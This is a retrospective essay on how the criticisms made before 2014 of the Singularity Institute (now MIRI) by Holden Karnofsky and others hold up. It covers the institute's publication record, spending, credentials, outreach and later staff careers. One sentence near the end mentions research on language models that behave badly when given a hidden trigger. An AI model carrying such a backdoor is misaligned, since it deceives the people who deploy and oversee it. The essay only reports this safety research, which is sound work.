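# How pre-2014 criticisms of the Singularity Institute's research look in retrospect

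## The Singularity Institute before 2014 and what its critics said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) will outgrow human control. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, usually shortened to the Singularity Institute, SIAI or SI. Its central idea was that before anyone built a machine much cleverer than humans, somebody had to work out how to give it goals that are good for people. The institute called a machine with such goals a Friendly AI. Researchers now call the problem of building one alignment.

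For most of its first thirteen years, the Singularity Institute had a handful of staff, no university behind it, and funding that came largely from a few rich donors. It put more effort into a conference and a blog than into research. Most well-known experts ignored it. A smaller number of outsiders agreed that the danger was real but doubted that the institute's staff were the right people to deal with it, or that their theories would ever be useful. These critics wrote down their doubts, mostly between 2010 and 2012, in enough detail that readers can now check them against what happened.

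### From speeding up AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Their original aim was nearly the opposite of the institute's present one. According to MIRI's own later account, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The name came from the "Singularity", a futurists' word for the point at which machines start designing better machines and people can no longer predict events. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* still gave the institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly, although it already listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects. Thinking about Friendly AI led him to conclude that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person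 and still pursue goals disastrous for people, and around 2003 the institute turned from hastening AI to making it safe.

Until 2004 the institute consisted only of Yudkowsky, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, and its later growth was mostly outside research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area to February 2005, and its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, to May 2006. The Summit, which the institute started with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, became a yearly conference on AI and other new technologies. Less Wrong, a community blog about clear reasoning, followed in February 2009. It grew out of the "Sequences", a very long series of essays by Yudkowsky on bias, decisions, morality and AI. Outreach of this sort took up most of the institute's effort between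 2006 and the start of 2013.

The institute had little money, and it came from few people. In *SIAI* (2011), an outsider who went through the tax filings traced $323,000 of the institute's 2007 income to three donors, including $125,000 from Thiel. Spending later rose from $644,669 in 2010 to $955,744 in 2011 and $1,314,099 in 2012, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

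In February 2011 some of the Institute's staff described their work to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors. Yudkowsky, on about $80,000 a year, was turning the Sequences into two popular books. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning panels of experts to clarify muddled subjects such as nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to place the group's ideas in academic venues, and two research fellows were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Visiting fellows, who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month, divided their time between modelling friendliness and asking why we see no alien civilisations. The staff also listed Friendly AI theory, but nothing in their account showed that it was the Institute's main purpose.

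Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, began narrowing the institute's work. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, and it handed its courses in reasoning to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. Because its name was so similar to the buyer's, the institute agreed to take a new one, which MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January. Researchers had also warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or partisan. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) presented the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

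In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) went further and chose to focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI over the explanatory and strategic writing that had made up much of its output. One reason was that groups at Oxford and Cambridge could now do the public outreach with more prestige than MIRI. Another was that mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting several contested beliefs about the future of AI, or even caring whether the problem is important.

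The institute's purpose was full-time research, but at the end of 2013 four of MIRI's five full-time employees worked in operations. The fifth was Yudkowsky. Much of that year's research came out of five workshops, which drew 35 researchers, most of them graduate students, postdocs or people working independently. Spending dropped to $702,093.

### The doubts before 2012

Karnofsky had been looking at the institute since at least 2010, two years before his best-known criticism of it. In a short GiveWell note that June, *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments that August, he gave as a reason that projects expecting some tangible result in the short or medium term are easier to hold to account and more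 likely to succeed, a point he repeated in nearly everything he later wrote on the subject.

Readers of Less Wrong were having the same argument. Some asked what qualified Yudkowsky, who had no degree, for the task he had taken on. Others asked what a politician or rich donor without technical knowledge should do when the institute warned of catastrophe and hundreds of specialists saw no danger. His defenders answered that he had thought and written about the problem for longer than almost anyone, and that there was hardly any field yet to be qualified in.

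At the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial premises, including that Friendly AI would be of astronomical value if somebody could build it first. But he wanted evidence that this team could contribute to it, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications. He said the institute's publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he doubted. The staff gave him three answers. They were already trying to publish in academic journals, though people around the institute disputed the worth of this policy. They had often changed course, as when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language called Flare that might have become well known. And inventions of general use in building AGI could help somebody else build an unfriendly one first. The last is a real argument, but it makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish a group that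 withholds its best work for safety from a group with no such work.

That May, Karnofsky spoke with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor. Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the discussion soon moved from the staff's competence to whether anyone could do useful work so early. Karnofsky compared such work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of death by AI in double digits, and that a man with a terminal illness does not do nothing because the timing for research is less than ideal. He compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite unlike what they imagined, and that the steps that seemed to defuse it might set it off.

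People who liked the institute shared some of these concerns. *SIAI*, the outsider's study of the tax filings, ended with a decision to donate and an open question about how donors would verify the value of the core research in the years to come.

### Karnofsky's post of May 2012

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky set out his whole case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on Less Wrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. GiveWell supported the refusal to recommend the institute, but he said the particular arguments were his own.

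Three of Karnofsky's objections concerned the institute's reasoning. First, he wrote that even if the institute built what it believed was a Friendly AI, and a hundred of the best-qualified people alive checked a formal argument that the AI's goals were safe, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The proof might contain an error, its definition of safety might fail to capture what people want, or the goals might be right but the machine's model of the world wrong. By the institute's own account, even a small error of this kind would probably be fatal, and nobody would have been able to find it by experiment. Second, he objected that the institute ignored "tool" AI, software that computes and displays options without acting on them. Third, he thought the institute's scenario depended on far more conditions than it first appeared to. Specialised programs might change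 the world, or improve the means of studying the problem, so much that any earlier theory became useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant".

These two high figures are estimates of different things. Karnofsky expected the institute's theory to have no effect. If it did have one, which he thought less likely, he expected harm, because the theory might encourage people to switch on a powerful agent they had never tested.

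The rest of Karnofsky's post dealt with the organisation, and he conceded that readers might find it personal. He argued that a charity handing out bed nets can point to a method that has worked before, whereas a group attempting something new asks donors to bet on its people. He found the arguments weak, the endorsements thin and the staff unwilling to test themselves. He also thought the staff believed they were more rational than other people without having shown it. In his view, the Sequences demonstrated skill at writing about rationality but not necessarily at practising it, just as someone might write good essays on basketball without being able to play. He also criticised the organisation over the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080, though that complaint concerns management rather than research.

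He concluded that "withholding funds from SI is likely better for its mission than donating to it", but he thought the case for the institute having some money was stronger than the case for its having as much as it did. He suggested that donors who cared about threats to human survival could put their gifts into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until its owner recommends a grant, and make it known that the money was reserved for a better organisation or an improved version of the institute.

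Supporters often answered such criticism by saying that with human survival at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected that argument, and so did the institute's leaders, who held that their chances were not tiny. Both sides therefore agreed that the size of the danger could not by itself justify a donation, so the case for giving depended on how good the group was and whether its work was relevant.

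Muehlhauser saw a draft and replied before publication. He wrote that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute in clear argumentative writing. Karnofsky counted this generous reply as a significant mark in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser named past competence as a correct complaint and tool AI as an incorrect one but did not sort the rest, so his reply committed him to less than it may seem.

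He was blunter in a comment under the post. Before September 2011, he wrote, the institute had very few peer-reviewed publications, no strategic plan and no list of the research problems it was working on. As an intern, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anybody donate. He said most of the fixes since then came straight from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits, and claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of function.

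### Six complaints about the research

Six complaints about the research itself run through these exchanges, and later events bear on every one of them.

1. *Low output.* Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that the institute published little for the number of people it employed.
2. *No relevant qualifications or achievements.* Karnofsky said in 2011 and again in 2012 that the staff lacked the technical credentials and the record one would expect of people attempting this work. Critics on Less Wrong asked the same about Yudkowsky.
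3. *No impressive endorsements.* If the stakes were so high and the arguments so good, Karnofsky reasoned, more eminent people ought to have said so. He had found no statement on record even from Thiel or Kurzweil that backed the institute's specific views.
4. *No feedback loops.* A feedback loop, in this sense, is a regular outside test that shows a group whether its work is succeeding. Karnofsky held that the institute passed up such tests, for instance the chance to develop harmless products that people would pay for.
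5. *Time spent on things other than research.* Karnofsky observed that the core staff seemed busier with Less Wrong, rationality training and popular books than with AI or its theory.
6. *Theory likely to prove irrelevant.* Karnofsky thought irrelevance the most likely fate of whatever theory the institute produced. Amodei had said in 2011 that its concepts might not apply at all to what actually happened.

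The list omits Karnofsky's charge that the staff overrated their own rationality because the testable part of that charge, the lack of outside achievements, is already the second complaint.

### What it would mean for the critics to have been right

A complaint of this kind is *vindicated* if it was true when the critic made it and the consequences the critic predicted followed. It is *overtaken by events* if it was true at the time but later stopped being true or stopped mattering. It is *mistaken* if it was false from the start or its main prediction failed. The fifth complaint described the institute well in May 2012 but no longer did in May 2013, because the institute had given up the Summit and the rationality courses. That change doesn't prove anyone wrong, which is why the second verdict is needed.

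People looking back also tend to confuse three questions: whether the complaint was true, whether its prediction came true, and whether the advice the critic drew from it was sound given what people could know then.

Surviving lists of papers, budgets and job descriptions answer most of the first question, and on several points Muehlhauser's own comment shows that the critics were right.

Predictions are harder to score. Someone who calls an outcome more than 90 per cent likely expects to be wrong occasionally, so one miss does not show that the reasoning was bad. Critics can also prompt changes that make their own forecasts wrong. Karnofsky hoped that his post would lead the institute to improve, and where it did, his complaint stopped applying partly because he had made it. It is hard to say how much his post contributed, since Muehlhauser had begun his reforms months earlier. By 2016 Karnofsky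 had publicly changed his mind on some of these matters, which is evidence about the predictions but little evidence about whether the institute deserved donations in 2012.

The best evidence on that last question is an argument in the comments beneath the post. One participant argued that the recent improvements had required more funding than the institute had in earlier years, so a donor who waited for improvement before giving would have waited for ever. If so, Karnofsky's advice was self-defeating. Muehlhauser disagreed, though he had every reason to agree. He replied that the list of research problems had taken him sixteen hours to write, and that the donor database, the strategic plan and the monthly reports had cost very little. He thought the institute had lacked good sense about running itself far more than it had lacked money. He still asked for more money, because the institute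 could now put it to use. A donor reading this in May 2012 had the director's own word that earlier gifts had gone to a badly run organisation, and about eight months' evidence that it was improving. Waiting was defensible on that evidence, however the theory later fared, and so was a modest gift from someone who trusted Muehlhauser to keep improving the institute.

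## Few papers and little peer review

Low output and time spent on things other than research are the easiest of the six complaints to check, because the institute's publication list and tax filings survive.

MIRI's list of its own publications has 23 entries for the years 2001 to 2011. Nine are papers for conferences on computing and philosophy, and nine are working papers or preprints posted straight online. In *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012), a post on Less Wrong, Muehlhauser counted the other five as peer-reviewed. Three of these were chapters in edited books, and two came from a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote four of the five alone, and Daniel Dewey, an outside research associate, wrote the other. By this count, Yudkowsky was the only staff member to get a paper through peer review in the institute's first eleven years, and the institute had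 never published in a journal.

Muehlhauser may have counted too strictly. Seven of the nine conference papers appeared in printed proceedings, and including them would raise the total to twelve, or about one a year. Karnofsky's complaint holds with either total, because the institute had about half a dozen staff in early 2011, besides the visiting fellows, and spent nearly $1 million that year.

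The post was meant as good news, since staff and associates had eight peer-reviewed papers due in 2012, more than in all previous years combined. Four of those were delayed, which Muehlhauser blamed on "the endless delays of the academic publishing world", but four others, three of them by associates, brought the year's total back to eight. The staff did worse than that total suggests. Muehlhauser had expected four papers from them and got one, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The final staff count also included three papers by Kaj Sotala, who joined only late in 2012.

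### Whether journals were worth the trouble

Muehlhauser had argued both sides of this question within a few weeks. In March 2011, before he was even an intern, he urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. He argued that this would make it look more credible in general and that some donors would take it more seriously. Short papers with good references would save the staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and writing in the usual academic style would help other able researchers understand the problems and perhaps solve some of them.

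In April he moved to the Bay Area, heard the case against journal publication, and posted it as *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He wrote that online articles, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's drafts, seemed to have had more readers and more effect than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise. He added that journals disfavored novel work, that reviewers had biases, and that it was easier to work with and influence academics who were already established, as Shulman was doing.

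Several readers were unconvinced. One wrote that referees' criticisms improve a paper, and that outsiders need the signal of peer review because referees stop an author from misdescribing rival theories or reviewing earlier work selectively. Another brought up Grigori Perelman, who put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without sending it to a journal. Others replied that journals published the proof later, and that one exceptional mathematician's case doesn't show what unrefereed papers are usually like. The best evidence for publishing online came from a commenter who had just read a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers University. Its introduction cited three inspirations, John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had put online in 2001, and discussed Yudkowsky at the greatest length. The commenter still wanted the institute to publish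 in mainstream venues.

By December Muehlhauser was director, and he made the case against journals again in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). He dropped the point about established academics and added one about delay, which he put at four months to two years. He said writers spend much of their time on revisions after the important ideas are already on paper. People seeking tenure have to put up with that, he argued, but the institute was trying to solve hard problems quickly. He thought it should publish more, mostly as blog posts and working papers.

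Muehlhauser was answering a comment by a Less Wrong user, quartz, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor* (2011). According to quartz, essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and this was probably a sign that it was doing little such research. Muehlhauser's points about journals don't answer that objection, because a group can avoid journals and still have outside mathematicians read its drafts and think well of them.

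Quartz also hoped to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, comparable to the standard works on causality and computation. Muehlhauser said he would love to see one too, and that this would require more research. MIRI's list includes no such textbook; the books on it are popular introductions, collections of essays and a debate.

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, conceded more in the comments under the video. A reader had written that an institute that releases no credible documents will appear to lack rigour, and may actually lack it. Muehlhauser replied that he couldn't agree more, and that he talked "almost non-stop" to his colleagues about the need to publish.

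By June 2012 he had abandoned both of his 2011 positions. He now thought papers were worth writing because busy scientists use peer review as a filter, because writing papers forced the institute to be clear and connect its ideas to existing work, and because papers showed that it could do serious research. He didn't list making new discoveries as a reason. He said almost all the real work on Friendly AI happened in conversation, by email and on forums. If so, counting papers misses most of the research, but donors had no other way to see the work.

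### The thirty to forty unwritten papers

In the same video Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had "something like 30-40 papers just waiting to be written". He said the conceptual work was finished and only the writers were missing. This was an appeal for recruits, but it also suggested to donors that the institute had done far more than its publications showed.

He published no list of those papers, so we can't check which were written. *Desired articles on AI risk?* (2012) is the closest substitute. This post from November 2012 names 17 forthcoming works, many of them by people elsewhere, and 26 articles that he wished somebody were writing. None of the 26 is on MIRI's list under the title he gave it, but four have a close counterpart there in subject, all from 2013: a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on machines that modify themselves, and three others on predicting AGI,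 on working out what a person would want if better informed, and on how fast an AI could improve itself. All four are drafts, working papers or technical reports with no outside publisher. A 2015 paper on how machines could learn human values, which was published in a book, might also count as a looser match.

Work already under way did better. Sotala's survey of possible responses to the risk from AGI appeared in a physics journal in 2014, and his paper with Stuart Armstrong on the poor record of AI predictions came out in 2012. Muehlhauser said in May 2012 that he alone had a dozen papers in development, with remote collaborators putting in most of the hours. MIRI's publication list has eight items from 2012 to 2014 with his name on them, four of which appeared in outside books or periodicals.

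Exactly 30 entries on the list date from 2012 and 2013, but this is weak evidence for the estimate because half of the 2013 entries are mathematics, some of which did not exist when he made the video. One of the main results came out of a workshop in November 2012.

The ideas may have been less finished than he believed, as people often discover when they first try to write an argument down. Or MIRI may have lost interest. Most of the 26 titles concern strategy and forecasting, and in April 2013 MIRI chose to concentrate on mathematics instead. Either way, a donor who counted on a backlog of 30 to 40 papers would have been disappointed.

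### From forum posts to published papers

Speed was the main attraction of working outside journals. In the video, Muehlhauser read out an account of the Polymath Project. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers had posted an unsolved problem on his blog in January 2009. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved it. Muehlhauser said the institute had already done the same, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and readers had proposed solutions and improved on them. The work then continued at a workshop and on a mailing list.

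The later history of that work only partly supports him. Yudkowsky was interested in cases where somebody has predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. He called his approach timeless decision theory and wrote it up as a working paper in 2010. By May 2012 the institute had engaged the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain it in a leading philosophy journal, but MIRI's list includes no such article. A working paper by Alex Altair compared decision theories of this kind in 2013. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein published part of a longer report on the subject in a conference volume in 2015. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares posted a paper on a successor theory, functional decision theory, and Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote a related paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020.

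So a discussion on a blog did contribute to work that a leading journal accepted. Acceptance came ten years after the working paper, though Muehlhauser had been anxious to avoid a delay of two years at most. The journals can't have caused much of the delay. The institute had put off the slow job of stating the theory in terms that philosophers could assess, and even the Polymath Project needed months to clean up its work after the first 37 days.

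Workshops produced drafts much faster. The November 2012 workshop led to a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, developed largely by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and MIRI had a draft online in 2013. According to *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, Christiano had lectured on the latest version at Harvard by October 2013 and was writing a journal article. MIRI still lists the 2013 paper as a draft and Christiano's 2014 paper on the subject as a technical report.

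### The record from 2013 to 2017

The table below combines the tax filings on ProPublica with the entries on MIRI's list. Technical papers are those on mathematics, decision theory or the design of AI, including surveys. "Published outside" means published in a journal, a book or a full conference, not only at a workshop. Each paper is counted in the year MIRI lists it under, even if it appeared in a journal later. The filings do not separate researchers from other employees, so total pay is only a rough guide to the size of the staff. At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was still the only full-time researcher.

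| Year | Spending ($ million) | Pay of all staff ($ million) | Technical papers | All papers published outside | Technical papers published outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2013 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 0.95 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The number of technical papers rose from two to eleven in 2013, while spending fell by nearly half. None of the eleven has an outside publisher, and the work that outside publishers did release that year was all philosophy, forecasting or strategy. By 2015, outside venues were publishing the technical work. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had a paper at Interactive Theorem Proving, an established conference on software that checks proofs, and an abridged paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on logic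 and rationality. The conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted two papers in 2016, and a paper that Andrew Critch first posted that year came out in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Over the five years from 2013, 15 of 52 technical papers reached a journal, book or full conference, and another six got as far as a workshop. Few were in journals. (The 2016 figure leaves out an abridged version of a paper already on the list, and includes one that the list still gives as forthcoming.)

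MIRI later counted ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. It spent about $2.09 million in those fifteen months, counting all of its 2015 spending and a quarter of the 2016 total. That gives 4.8 papers per million dollars, or about $209,000 per paper. The rate is a bad measure, because it would have led donors to prefer the MIRI of 2013, which had one full-time researcher and could get none of its mathematics published elsewhere. On the table's broader count, MIRI produced nearly 16 technical papers per million dollars that year and fewer than three in 2017.

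The 2013 papers were cheap largely because most of their authors were not on the full-time staff. Some of the papers were also very short. A count of papers gives a brief technical note the same weight as *Logical Induction* (2016), which had five authors and was long enough to need a separate abridgement. The spending figure also covers fundraising, offices and events, and all forms of pay made up only 38 per cent of it in 2015. Papers can also appear years after the money was spent, as Critch's did.

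The complaint about low output was right for the period up to 2012. Karnofsky took the low output as a sign that donations were not turning into research, and donors had indeed got little research for their money. The complaint no longer applied from 2013, when one full-time researcher and a changing group of visitors began to produce roughly as many technical papers each year as the institute had produced papers of any kind in its busiest earlier year. A stricter critic who wanted refereed technical work had to wait until 2015, and then got only a handful of papers a year. The years after 2018 are a separate case because MIRI decided that year not to publish by default.

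### Whether the movement had to come first

Nobody at the institute denied that it had spent much of its time on other things. Muehlhauser acknowledged this in the October 2013 conversation with Open Philanthropy, but he did not accept that the time had been wasted.

His defence in the 2011 video was that nobody can experiment with an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, so people working on the problem have to reason unusually well and need supporters who can follow the argument. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches rationality through its plot, brought in perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money from that summer's fundraising drive.

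In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, he put more weight on the need to build a movement first. He argued that a Friendly AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough clever, altruistic people who cared about the risk, and that both would come mainly from building a movement. Karnofsky granted that some of his criticisms had less force against an institute with such a broad mission, but he thought this mission also called for stronger evidence that the institute was good at it.

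The defence has some merit. Muehlhauser himself went from contributor on Less Wrong to director in 2011, and the site's readers worked on Yudkowsky's decision problems without pay. The Summit conference also began to make a surplus in 2010, according to *SIAI*. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) says that most of the proceeds from the Summit's sale were to go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The filings on ProPublica show about $698,000 from asset sales in 2012 and 2013 combined, almost as much as MIRI spent in all of 2013, but they don't show how much of this came from the Summit.

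The claim that outreach had to come first is harder to believe. MIRI began its mathematical research in earnest on about $700,000 a year, well short of a few million and not much more than it had spent in 2010, so a lack of money can't have held the work back in between. A shortage of people is a better explanation, but outreach sometimes replaced research that had already started. In February 2011 the visiting fellows were formalising and revising updateless decision theory, a close relative of Yudkowsky's theory. Their programme was to end that March, and staff told GiveWell (2011) that the next one would be a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to mid-August.

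Karnofsky's complaint about time was therefore right for the years up to 2012, but it no longer applied from 2013. The outreach was probably worth doing, since so many researchers probably wouldn't have come to the 2013 workshops if they had never heard of the institute. But the institute could also have afforded a small research programme alongside it from about 2010.

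## Missing credentials and outside achievements

With so few papers to read, donors had to judge the institute largely by its people. In 2012, Karnofsky saw "no qualifications or achievements" to suggest that the staff were well suited to understanding the main questions about AI or to coordinating the construction of a Friendly AI. Patents, which he had mentioned in 2011, would have counted as well as degrees, and he said that more impressive achievements might change his mind.

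Other critics did ask for degrees. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky summed up a reaction he often met as "Why should I believe anything Yudkowsky says? He doesn't have a PhD!" He doubted that this was people's real reason. He thought they rejected his ideas at once because they sounded like science fiction, then looked for a respectable justification and found the missing doctorate. If he got one, he expected them to ask for fame and a tenured post instead. His example was Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of his ideas on molecular machines and earned a PhD for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had told Drexler to get a doctorate never changed their minds.

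Yudkowsky may have been right about their motives, but a donor still needs to know whether the missing doctorate matters. The economist Robin Hanson replied under the post that it can matter, and that Yudkowsky should care much more about experts who could build on his work than about the average listener.

### What a doctorate would have shown

A doctorate is evidence to strangers that someone has learned an existing field, finished a long piece of original work and satisfied examiners who could find the mistakes in it. The training also involves a lot of failure. One reader of Yudkowsky's post described how science students build detailed models that fit all the data, then see nine out of ten fail when tested. Self-taught programmers get similar correction because bad code doesn't run, but people get very little when they teach themselves to reason about machines that don't exist yet.

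Credentials were less informative about Friendly AI researchers in 2012 because no university taught the subject. A doctorate in AI would have shown that its holder could make programs more capable, but not that the holder had ever thought about the programs' goals. Yudkowsky had once written, half-jokingly, that such a doctorate might count against an applicant.

This defence holds for the institute's aim but not for its methods. The open problems Muehlhauser listed in his 2011 video were largely mathematical. They included how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite its own code, and how to extend a formal theory of learning to richer kinds of logic. Universities examine people in logic, mathematics and computer science, and a good record in any of these would have been relevant. Muehlhauser told viewers "We don't need you to have a Ph.D.", but when someone asked what he would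 do with $100 million, he said the institute would probably try to hire the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers.

Yudkowsky also thought he had more to learn. In August 2010 a Less Wrong post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, complained that people were donating considerable sums although no third party had examined the institute's reasoning. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that scientists had no incentive to read very long arguments by outsiders. He also said he planned to finish his book, "learn math for a year", and then return to Friendly AI research, he hoped for good. So ten years after the institute's founding, its main researcher was putting off its main research until he had studied more. This supports Karnofsky better than the missing degree does, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky knew little, since good mathematicians also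 take time off to learn new mathematics.

### The staff in 2012 and the people MIRI hired later

Yudkowsky never attended college. John Horgan, who interviewed him in 2008, wrote in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (Scientific American, 2016) that his essays "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", but counted this as part of their charm. Shulman had a philosophy degree from Harvard, according to World Transformed, and had attended law school at New York University and worked at a hedge fund and a law firm. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he became director, and his promotion took a researcher away from a small team. Shulman's record suggests ability, but neither he nor Muehlhauser had the training that the mathematical problems required.

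The institute's outside collaborators came closer to what Karnofsky wanted. One of them, Christiano, had worked with Scott Aaronson, then a well-known computer scientist at MIT, on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that the laws of physics would make impossible to copy. Aaronson introduced him as a collaborator and former MIT undergraduate in *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (October 2013). Working with Aaronson was a clear outside achievement, but Christiano was never on the institute's permanent staff.

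Once MIRI chose to focus on mathematics, it hired people trained for it. Soares, a former Google engineer, and Fallenstein joined in 2014. Critch, Patrick LaVictoire and Scott Garrabrant, who all had doctorates in mathematics, had joined by 2016. MIRI then started research that required writing software and also looked for programmers. In its review of 2018, MIRI said it had aimed to hire ten new researchers by the end of 2019 but now thought six to eight more likely. Three had joined in 2018, including Edward Kmett, a prominent developer of Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

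Karnofsky's complaint about qualifications was therefore true in 2012, but as far as mathematics goes it had been overtaken by events by 2016.

### The claim to be unusually rational

Karnofsky assessed the staff's belief that they were unusually rational using a test from Yudkowsky, who had warned his readers not to call anyone a rationalist except the person who actually ends up winning. Karnofsky wrote that, by this standard, the best evidence would be prizes, successful companies, clear innovations, wealth or power, and that the staff did not stand out on any of these. He expected the belief to do damage because people who hold it may dismiss critics as less rational when they should be re-examining their own arguments, hire and listen to people who already agree with them, and put too much trust in theories they have never tested.

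An earlier Less Wrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), went further. It argued that the staff made claims so hard to believe that they discredited the whole subject of human extinction, and that donations to the institute therefore did more harm than good.

Muehlhauser conceded a good deal in his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He still thought the staff were more rational than most people, but he wrote that they, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality. He had told colleagues that one reason to start the Center for Applied Rationality was that the institute needed to improve its own reasoning. He also argued that success is only a weak sign of rationality in the sense that psychologists use the word. Karnofsky answered that it is a strong sign among people with good educations and secure lives.

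Muehlhauser had the better argument about wealth and power. People who choose poorly paid work on an unpopular problem will seldom get rich, however well they reason. How the staff ran the institute is fairer evidence of how well they reasoned, because they were trying to run it well and good advice was easy to find. Muehlhauser himself attributed the bad management to "a gap in general rationality". When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

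Yudkowsky's early forecasts don't strengthen his record either. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) notes that until at least 1999 he expected molecular machines to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default. He was about 20 then, so the forecast is weak evidence about his judgement in 2012, but it was apparently a large part of the case for founding the institute.

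The best evidence against this criticism is that the institute noticed an important problem early. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI had discussed in depth how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. That was good judgement about one subject, but it doesn't show that the staff reasoned unusually well in general. They had no better evidence to offer when Karnofsky asked for it, so he was right about this part of his complaint.

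### Where staff and collaborators went next

Several people who worked at or with the institute later had notable careers. Dewey, the research associate who wrote one of the institute's few peer-reviewed papers, is listed in a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 he was in charge of grants on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for GiveWell, which had refused to recommend MIRI, and later directed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy. Critch moved to an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

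Others went to AI companies or into government. Christiano led safety research at OpenAI and then founded his own research group. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Evan Hubinger, who interned at MIRI in 2018 and later joined its staff, moved to Anthropic, where he led a well-known study of language models that behave badly when given a hidden trigger. In 2018 MIRI gave Carroll Wainwright a grant to retrain for work on AI safety. He went on to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, and then to OpenAI, where he co-wrote its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions.

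These careers show that the institute could attract very able people, in some cases years before the subject had any prestige. They are much weaker evidence about the staff Karnofsky was judging. Of these six people, only Muehlhauser was an employee in May 2012. Hubinger and Wainwright arrived years later, and Christiano had shown his talent at MIT. The lab researchers did their best-known work mostly elsewhere, with equipment and colleagues that MIRI didn't have.

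A list like this also leaves out people who had unremarkable careers, and there is no full record of the visiting fellows and workshop guests. The 2018 figures give some idea of the proportions. MIRI ran eight workshops for programmers and computer scientists that year. One participant joined its staff, four became interns, about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others had since gone to work on safety elsewhere. That is a respectable result for a recruitment drive, but MIRI can't tell how many of them would have entered the field without the workshops.

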